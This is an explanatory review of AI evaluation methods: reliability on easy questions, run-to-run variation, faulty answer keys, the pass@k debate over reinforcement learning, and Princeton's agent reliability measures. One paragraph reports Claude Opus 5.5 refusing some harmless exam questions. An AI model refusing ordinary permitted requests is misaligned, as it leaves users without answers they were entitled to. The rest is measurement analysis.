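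A company might reasonably run a model at low effort on easy questions to save money, but on this exam that choice would have cut GPT-6.2 Astra's overall family score from 92% to 74%. Its accuracy would have fallen by only three points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little of the decline.

### Weak links within a family

A model that lacked a skill, such as identifying colours, should fail several questions in the same family. But among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one question and got the other three right on all six runs.

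Kelly and colleagues also compared each family score with pass^4 raised to the fourth power, which is roughly what the score would be if failures on the four questions were unrelated. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, compared with 77.4% by this calculation. For the top 12 models, the difference ranged from 1.9 to 7.8 points. Grouping four easy questions at random would therefore give nearly the same score as grouping them by family. Users also can't infer much from a failure in one family about whether the model will fail on similar questions.

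However, different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, but got the other three questions wrong in only 11 runs combined. In families that at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of the wrong runs on average. The researchers calculate that this share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family.

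Random slips and sensitivity to wording can't easily explain why models from different companies fail the same question. More likely, some variants are harder for models in a way the question writers didn't notice, perhaps because one object partly hides another. Some variants may also have faults that the audit missed. In either case, the exam measures robustness less cleanly than intended, because the variants are supposed to be equally hard.

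### Is it a reliability floor?

Many benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve, which Kelly and colleagues call its capability ceiling. They present the family score as a measure of the "reliability floor", meaning how dependably a model does elementary tasks. The exam can't establish a minimum for all easy questions, however, because a model might be less reliable on some other kind. It might also be more reliable on the easy questions that people usually ask, because the exam consists of questions that models have failed.

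This filter was much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept an exact-answer question only if every model failed it. Here, one failure in 20 runs across five models was enough. If every model had a 2% chance of error on a question, the question would pass the filter about a third of the time. The last step made the exam harder, because where the audit had found no faulty variant to drop, the researchers dropped one that models usually got right.

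The researchers acknowledge that the questions target models' blind spots and are not a fair sample of everyday use. They reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished writing the questions, and that models did about as well on the seeds as on the variants. The first point answers part of the objection, since the newer models weren't used to filter the questions during writing. But they also say they used answers from models in the final test to help audit the questions and choose which variants to drop, and newer models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same companies. The second point doesn't help much, because the researchers selected the variants for failures too.

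#### Refusals and grading

The exam counts a refusal as a failure, and only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The researchers argue that a model shouldn't refuse such harmless questions. Counting refusals as failures is fair if the score is meant to measure whether a user gets the right answer every time. A user who mainly wants to avoid being misled would want refusals reported separately, as the researchers do in a breakdown of failures. Counting every refusal, cut-off response and software error as correct would only swap three pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

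Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including those of other Gemini models. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check a sample answer from every question that a model had failed. From this they estimate that about 3% of the answers marked wrong, or 0.3% of all answers, may have been right. If such errors fell at random, they would lower a perfect model's family score by about five points. The drop would be smaller if they were concentrated on a few questions. The check covered only answers marked wrong, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The researchers acknowledge that the grader might favour Gemini models, though the two models with the highest family scores came from OpenAI.

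#### The missing human comparison

People answered the seeds in the final exam correctly 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models were more accurate than that across all four questions in each family. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had already removed the seeds that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that step, human accuracy was 80.3%.

People did not take the 16-answer test. If human errors were independent, a person who was right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time, which is lower than every model's family score except Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's. People would probably do better than this, because some are more careful than others and some questions cause more slips. They would also remember a question they had just answered, whereas each model run starts afresh.

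Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their human baseline, but report that the results hardly change when they keep only the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. On those families, the gap between the two family measures ranges from 7.0 to 80.6 points, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 on the full exam. This is good evidence that the models' failures don't come from a few questions that people also find difficult. But four people each solving a question once doesn't show that one person would solve it and its variants 16 times, so the exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people on easy questions. It still shows that the models' errors are common enough to matter to anyone who wants to automate such tasks.

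### Variation on harder problems

Testers also need to know how much results vary from run to run on harder problems. In ReasonBENCH, Potamitis and colleagues compared 12 models, and ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, or searching through a tree of partial solutions. The researchers ran every configuration 30 times on six tasks, including science problems, programming and questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

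On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so running each strategy once would fail to rank the better one first nearly a quarter of the time. The best model tested on the same task beat its closest rival in 88% of paired runs.

The researchers tried several ways to reduce this variation. Better prompts and answer extraction raised the average scores but left the spread unchanged. More reasoning effort didn't reliably improve either for the three models they tested, and it cost more because it produced more tokens. Judging partial solutions more accurately did help. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. Scores rose and varied less when the researchers used a perfect check to identify promising partial solutions instead of relying on the strategy's own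 estimate.

The finding on reasoning effort seems to conflict with Humanity's First Exam, where more effort often raised the family score a great deal. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured different things. ReasonBENCH's main results concern how much the total score varies from run to run. A steady total is weak evidence of consistency, because changes on individual questions partly cancel out. For example, if a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 questions on every run, its total has a standard deviation of only five points, but its pass^4 is about 6%. A model that always solves the same 50 questions has the same average accuracy, no variation in its total and a pass^4 of 50%.

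Potamitis and colleagues also looked at scores on individual questions and found that most of the variation came from differences between tasks, questions and systems, and from some questions suiting some systems better than others. Overall differences between runs explained only about 1%. About a quarter of the variation was left unexplained, for models and strategies alike, and most of that must come from the same system getting different scores on the same question. Some of it may come from the grading, since the judge model for Humanity's Last Exam can grade the same answer differently between runs.

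### Rare errors and faulty answer keys

Researchers often stop using a benchmark once models reach 90% to 95% accuracy, assuming that most remaining errors are faults in the questions or answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the revised sets platinum benchmarks.

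The assumption was partly right. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, models averaged 18.8 errors on the original 300 questions and 4.3 on the 273 that the researchers kept. On GSM8K, the source of GSM-Symbolic's problems, the average fell from 10.1 errors to 5.2. In eight of the 14 benchmarks where this comparison was possible, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the apparent errors. The researchers also removed at least a quarter of their sample from HotpotQA, which ReasonBENCH uses.

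But the faulty questions had hidden real errors. Every model got at least one of the 274 clean GSM8K questions wrong. Most models also failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", answering that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. These were the leading models of January 2025, so their error rates are out of date.

Some of the rare errors followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes calculated correctly that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems of this kind and found that the model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. This pattern would be hard to notice in a benchmark whose answer key contains errors, because a few strange failures would look like more faulty questions.

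Wrong reference answers lower family scores more than they lower pass^4. If a random 5% of reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would have a pass^4 of 95% but would score only about 81% on families of four, which is roughly what Gemini 4 Carbon got on Humanity's First Exam. The exam's audit was strict, so its true rate of faults is probably much lower, but the best models fail so few questions that even a few faults would matter. For example, there were about 11 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solved. If five of them had wrong reference answers, and each was the only failure in its family, correcting them would raise the model's family score from 92% to about 96%.

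The platinum method can miss a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key, because the researchers inspected only questions that some model got wrong. Their clean sets are also small, some with as few as 100 questions. A model that makes no errors on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one question in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 right answers in a row on different questions, and a single faulty reference answer would spoil the result.

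## Repeated sampling and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Coverage (pass@k) gives a model full credit for one right answer in k runs, whereas Humanity's First Exam fails a model for one wrong answer in 16. Since 2025, coverage has been the main evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning, the training behind most reasoning models. One side holds that this training teaches models to solve new problems, and the other that it only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve with enough attempts.

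### Estimating pass@k

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each run, it fails k independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its coverage on that problem is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate coverage. They could run the model k times and check whether it succeeds at least once, but this gives only a yes or no for each problem, so chance has a large effect on the score. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used a steadier method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs. They ran it 200 times on each problem and calculated how often a random selection of k of those runs would include a success.

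Suppose c of n runs are right. There are C(n, k) ways to select k runs, and C(n − c, k) of these selections contain only wrong answers. The rest contain at least one right answer, which gives the formula from the previous section:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Any k of the n runs are k independent attempts, so the average over all selections is an unbiased estimate, neither too high nor too low on average. A simpler shortcut is to put c ÷ n in place of p in the first formula, but this gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, with p = 50% and two runs, the true pass@2 is 75%. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% or 100% when zero, one or two runs are right, which averages 62.5%. If one run in 200 is right, the unbiased formula gives a pass@100 of 50% and the shortcut gives 39%. The unbiased figure is 50% because the correct run has an even chance of being among the 100 selected.

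Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems when given one attempt at each, and solved 70.2% at least once when given 100. The best sampling temperature depended on the number of attempts. For one small version of the model, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include a correct one.

Many researchers now treat coverage (pass@k) at large k as a measure of what a model can solve at all, which they call its reasoning boundary. As k grows, coverage approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses coverage to measure this boundary but stops at k = 8 to save computation. A problem that the model solves on 1% of runs has about an 8% chance of counting as solved at k = 8, so a small k can miss many problems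 that the model is able to solve.

### Choosing from thousands of answers

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that coverage can rise substantially with repeated sampling. They sampled two Llama 3 models 10,000 times per problem on arithmetic, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, they gave a DeepSeek model 250 attempts per issue. It resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. Sampling a weaker model several times could also cost less than using a stronger one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o resolved 24% for $39.

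Mathematics problems usually lack the tests that identify a working fix in programming. Llama 3 8B's coverage on competition problems rose from 82.9% with 100 runs to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer rated highest by a separate scoring model, and combining the two methods. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

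More runs don't help a majority vote when the right answer is rare. If a model gives the right answer on 1% of runs and the same wrong answer on 30%, extra runs make the wrong answer more certain to win. A scoring model has to rate the rare right response above thousands of wrong ones, and every new wrong response is another chance for it to make a mistake. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on accuracy, which a user reaches only by recognising right answers perfectly.

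Automatic checks are also sometimes wrong. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same fix. In the programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the set listed as correct. One arithmetic problem had a wrong reference answer. The smaller Llama model gave that answer on some runs, but the larger one never did in 10,000 runs.

### Base models overtake trained ones

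In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the right ones. The model before this training is called the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained versions at values of k up to 1,024. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME. They also tested two programming models and one that reads images.

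Trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of runs and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

The curves can cross if training makes some problems nearly certain to be solved and others nearly impossible. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any run, while the trained version always solves six and never solves the other four. Training has raised accuracy from 10% to 60%, but the base model has higher expected coverage with nine or more runs per problem.

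Yue and colleagues saw similar changes on individual problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not and failed to solve four that the base model did. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though this check covered only two problems. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was limited by that of their base models, and that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. By contrast, distillation, here meaning training on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole coverage curve.

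Some of their more detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and after training with several algorithms. The most common, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Omni-MATH here means 821 problems that the researchers kept out of training.

| Version | Omni-MATH accuracy (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 pass@256 (%) |
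|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

Longer GRPO training steadily lowered coverage on Omni-MATH. But Reinforce++ nearly matched the accuracy of the longest GRPO run without losing coverage, and on MATH500 most of the trained versions had slightly higher coverage than the base model. So with up to 256 samples per problem, a large gain in accuracy doesn't always come with a loss of coverage.

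### Lucky answers

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that many of the base models' successes at large k could be luck. A grader that checks only the final answer gives credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and a large k gives the model many chances to produce one. The table shows the coverage on one problem for different chances of success per sample.

| Chance of success per run (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass@256 (%) | pass@1,024 (%) |
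|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 23 | 64 |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses, each with a 0.1% chance of being right, would score 64% at k = 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 runs, the base model solved every problem.

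*Large Language Monkeys* reports another likely case of guessing raising coverage. A model with only 160 million parameters had an accuracy of 0.27% on competition mathematics, but its coverage reached 57% after 10,000 attempts per problem. No model in the same family solved any competitive programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models had seen too little code in training. That may explain the programming result, but guessing probably still explains much of the coverage in mathematics.

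Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of runs. In school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, but the AIME check is too small to show how much it contributed to the base model's lead there.

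### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. A run succeeds only if both its written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) and its final answer are right. The estimator stays the same, except that c counts only runs that meet both conditions.

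One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a small DeepSeek model judge each solution's reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up when only final answers counted, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead when the reasoning also had to be correct, even at 1,024 runs per problem. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so leaked solutions can't explain the result on those problems.

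The advantage didn't extend to every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model also found sound solutions within a few runs, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The AIME result depends on the judge. Over 1,024 runs, even a judge that rarely accepts bad reasoning will accept some, which would help the base model and shrink the gap. But the gap would grow if the judge rejected sound solutions from the base model because they were written less clearly. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable.

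### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues set a minimum success rate for each problem. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its runs. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with these weights:

weight at τ = k(1 − τ)^(k−1)

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the average equals accuracy. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%, so coverage barely distinguishes problems the model solves often from those it rarely solves.

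The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three trained versions, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from those in training. KL-Cov is a method designed to keep a model's responses varied during training.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Solved on at least 20% of runs (%) | Solved on at least 80% of runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
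| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

The base model reliably solved hardly any problems. On a harder version of the probability problems, it compared well at thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%. The measure also distinguishes GRPO from GSPO, which had nearly equal accuracy. GRPO solved more problems at the lower threshold, and GSPO solved more at the higher one.

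These results show that the trained models are more useful to someone who can make only a few attempts. They don't show that training lets a model solve something its base model never could, which was the original question. No single success-rate threshold suits everyone. A 1% success rate may be enough for a programmer with reliable tests, but it is nearly worthless to a user who can't check the answers.

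### Training that extends coverage

Longer training might eventually widen what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours solutions the model already finds often, which can narrow its range, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, however, coverage kept falling as GRPO training went on. The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of training.

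GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every response in the group fails, because no response beats the average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the problems a model would have to learn from to extend its coverage. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model had solved rarely or never in 256 runs, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them before using GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of this gain may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends coverage.

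Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, extended coverage without a teacher. They noticed that if a model solves a problem in about one run in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise coverage, but it can make the model's responses less varied. They therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. Their method, unlike GRPO, makes wrong responses less likely even when every response in the group is wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

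During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided much of this loss.

The base model might have solved some of the newly solved problems without further training. If it has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem in each run, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 runs, and it could well succeed in a second set. The experiment that trained only on failures is better evidence because it compared total coverage rather than starting from a list of the base model's failures.

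The full method from Chen, Zheng and colleagues mostly preserved coverage instead of extending it. On three of four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 9 to 13 points and pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar trade-off that November. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or both. On OlympiadBench, pass@128 was 68.8% for the base model, 66.4% after training on easy problems, 69.9% after hard ones and 67.9% after both. When they trained on hard problems for four times as long, total coverage fell because the model forgot how to solve easier problems, but its coverage of problems the base model had never solved kept rising. Luck in choosing those problems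 could explain an initial gain, but not a steady rise with training.

Forgetting may also explain why studies disagree. If a base model already solves most of a benchmark, training can make it forget how to solve many of those problems. On unfamiliar tasks it solves few problems to begin with, so it has little to forget and new successes raise the total. Nguyen and colleagues use this to explain the results of ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged training extended coverage on tasks where the base model did poorly.

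Two other reports from 2026 found gains with no obvious loss of coverage. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined existing problems into new ones for training and improved pass@k for models of several sizes, though k went no higher than 32. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose average and best-of-K performance both rose throughout large-scale reinforcement learning. This second result matters because most of the other evidence comes from much smaller training runs on mathematics.

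### Does higher accuracy have to cost coverage?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training that raises accuracy lowers coverage. Suppose a model tries algebra on half its runs and geometry on the other half. Algebra always solves 80 of 100 problems, geometry always solves the other 20, and neither method solves any of the other's problems. Each problem then has a 50% chance of being solved on a given run. If training raises the share of algebra runs to 90%, accuracy rises from 50% to 74%, but the chance of solving each geometry problem falls from 50% to 10%. With five runs per problem, coverage, the expected share of problems solved at least once, is 97% for the base model and 88% for the trained model.

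Liu's theorem covers any number of strategies. If each is the only one that can solve some of the problems, every gain in accuracy lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. If the problems affected include those that were hardest for the base model, the base model must overtake the trained one at some value of k. The exception is a strategy that does at least as well as the others on every problem, because a model can use it more often without lowering its chance of success on any problem.

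Liu concludes from a theorem that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies and so excludes new ones from the start. In the theorem's setting, training also never reduces a strategy's probability to zero, so with enough runs the trained model would still solve everything the base model could. The theorem explains well why the curves cross, but it cannot show whether training ever produces a new way of solving a problem.

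### Where the dispute stands

Nguyen and colleagues still described the question as open in November 2026. The claim that training can't extend coverage at all now looks too strong, given the gains from training on hard problems. But ordinary training on a mixture of problems often reduces coverage at large k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also found that more questions went from some verified successes to none than from none to some. It is harder to establish whether the new successes reflect new methods or very rare old ones, because no finite number of failures proves that a model's chance of success before training was zero.

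Pass@k detects ability that a single run usually misses, but it doesn't show how rarely that ability appears. At k = 256, a problem solved on 1% of runs and one solved on half of them both count as almost fully solved, even though the first takes 100 attempts on average to produce a right answer and the second takes two.

Total coverage also doesn't show which problems a model gained or lost in training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost. Testers could go further and publish the number of correct runs and total runs for every problem. Anyone could then calculate accuracy, pass@k for any k up to that total, and the share of problems that meet the success rate they need.

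## The Princeton reliability profile: twelve measures for AI agents

Most of the tests above measure one or two properties of a model. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure several together, in agents that browse the web, run code or change bookings. They give each agent twelve scores, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and combine eight of them into one reliability score. Their main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose fast.

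The four groups of measures come from industries in which failures can be deadly. American regulators require flight-critical software to run the same way every time, and aircraft sensors to keep working through extreme temperatures and vibration. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. These industries also assess the severity of failures separately from their frequency, so aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

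Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this probability for agents yet. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure (an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route), and there is no fixed list of the tasks and conditions an agent will face. They offer the profile as a set of measurements to use until a formal definition is possible.

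### The two tests and the protocol

GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to take steps such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation. The easiest questions need one or two steps and the hardest need six or more. People typically get over 90% right. Each question has a short answer that software can check. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of the questions.

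Their other test is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit had found faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for these tasks, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel, and some tasks asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

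The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They also ran the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, with simulated technical faults, and with changes to the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. On each benchmark, all the models used the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back.

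### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The first version of the paper used a faulty formula. The table compares the two formulas for a task with five runs.

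| Successful runs out of five | Score with the first formula | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains the mistake, which four readers had pointed out. The first formula divided the sample variance of the runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. For five runs, the sample variance is 1.25 times p(1 − p), so every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero.

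The divisor mattered more than the choice of variance, which the tracker lists as the cause. With the ordinary variance, p(1 − p), the ratio would have been exactly 1 and every mixed task would still have scored zero. The corrected formula works because it divides by ¼, the largest variance a success rate can have, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

The faulty score is simply the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page still uses it and gives 0.538, or 14 of the 26 airline tasks. The corrected score is harder to interpret and somewhat too high when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.20, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

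A larger problem is that failing every time also counts as consistent, so an agent that rarely succeeds is bound to score well. At 13% accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.55, while at 50% accuracy it could be close to zero. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, Claude 3 Haiku, succeeded on 12.9% of runs and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. The three agents it tied with had accuracies between 68% and 80%. Pass^k would have easily separated Claude 3 Haiku from the other three, because it can't be higher than accuracy.

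Rabanser and colleagues chose this design to keep consistency separate from accuracy, because people can plan around failures that always fall on the same tasks. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but the score is useful only alongside the accuracy figure, since an agent can fail consistently at nearly every task and leave people to do almost all the work.

The other three consistency measures compare how an agent works from run to run. Two of them look only at successful runs and compare the kinds of action the agent took and the order it took them in. Order matters because an agent that sometimes charges a customer before checking the stock, and sometimes after, can fail in different ways if something interrupts it. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the kinds of action and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order, so the agents mostly chose similar actions each time but varied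 the sequence. The last measure compares the resources used, such as cost, time and number of calls.

Greater capability did not reliably make agents more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistency also depended on the test. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA, where the model's outcome consistency was 0.60. It would score 0.60 if, for example, all five runs had the same outcome on three of every eight tasks and split four to one on the rest.

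### Robustness

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = accuracy with paraphrases ÷ accuracy with original instructions, up to a maximum of 1

The researchers calculate robustness to technical faults and to changes in the environment in the same way. Environment changes include renaming a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

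GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. A paraphrase can make a task easier, which can offset real losses on other tasks. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The software filtered out only formatting errors and very short paraphrases, so it would not have caught this.

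On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a small misreading does more damage there than on the airline tasks, because it can lead the agent to run a different web search, while the airline's tools allow only a few sensible actions.

Robustness to technical faults looked much better. Fourteen of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 on GAIA, and the researchers conclude that agents handle real technical failures well. That conclusion is doubtful because the high scores may owe as much to automatic retries as to the agents. In the researchers' protocol, the software starts a fault on 20% of tool calls, then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting failure. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would meet such a failure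 on about a third of its tasks.

The ratios also don't reflect an agent's original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% has a robustness of 0.90, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 9%. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had a combined robustness of 0.98 and GPT-5.5 had 0.97, though GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often. A buyer choosing between them would learn more from the accuracy each reached with paraphrased instructions.

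### Predictability

Predictability here means that an agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail. After a task, the agent is prompted to review its record of the conversation and rate its confidence from 0 to 100, considering whether it met errors, whether the task was ambiguous and whether it checked its work. Three scores use these ratings. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error, with ten equal-width bins, and discrimination is AUROC. The Brier-based score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better, as for all twelve measures.

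The table shows these and other scores on the 26 airline tasks, from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 20.5 | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
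| Brier-based score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues count calibration among the clearest improvements in recent models, especially Claude models. But calibration can improve just because accuracy rises toward the stated confidence, as happened on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence after every task. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and its Brier-based score from 0.35 to 0.83. These numbers are close to the actual figures for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

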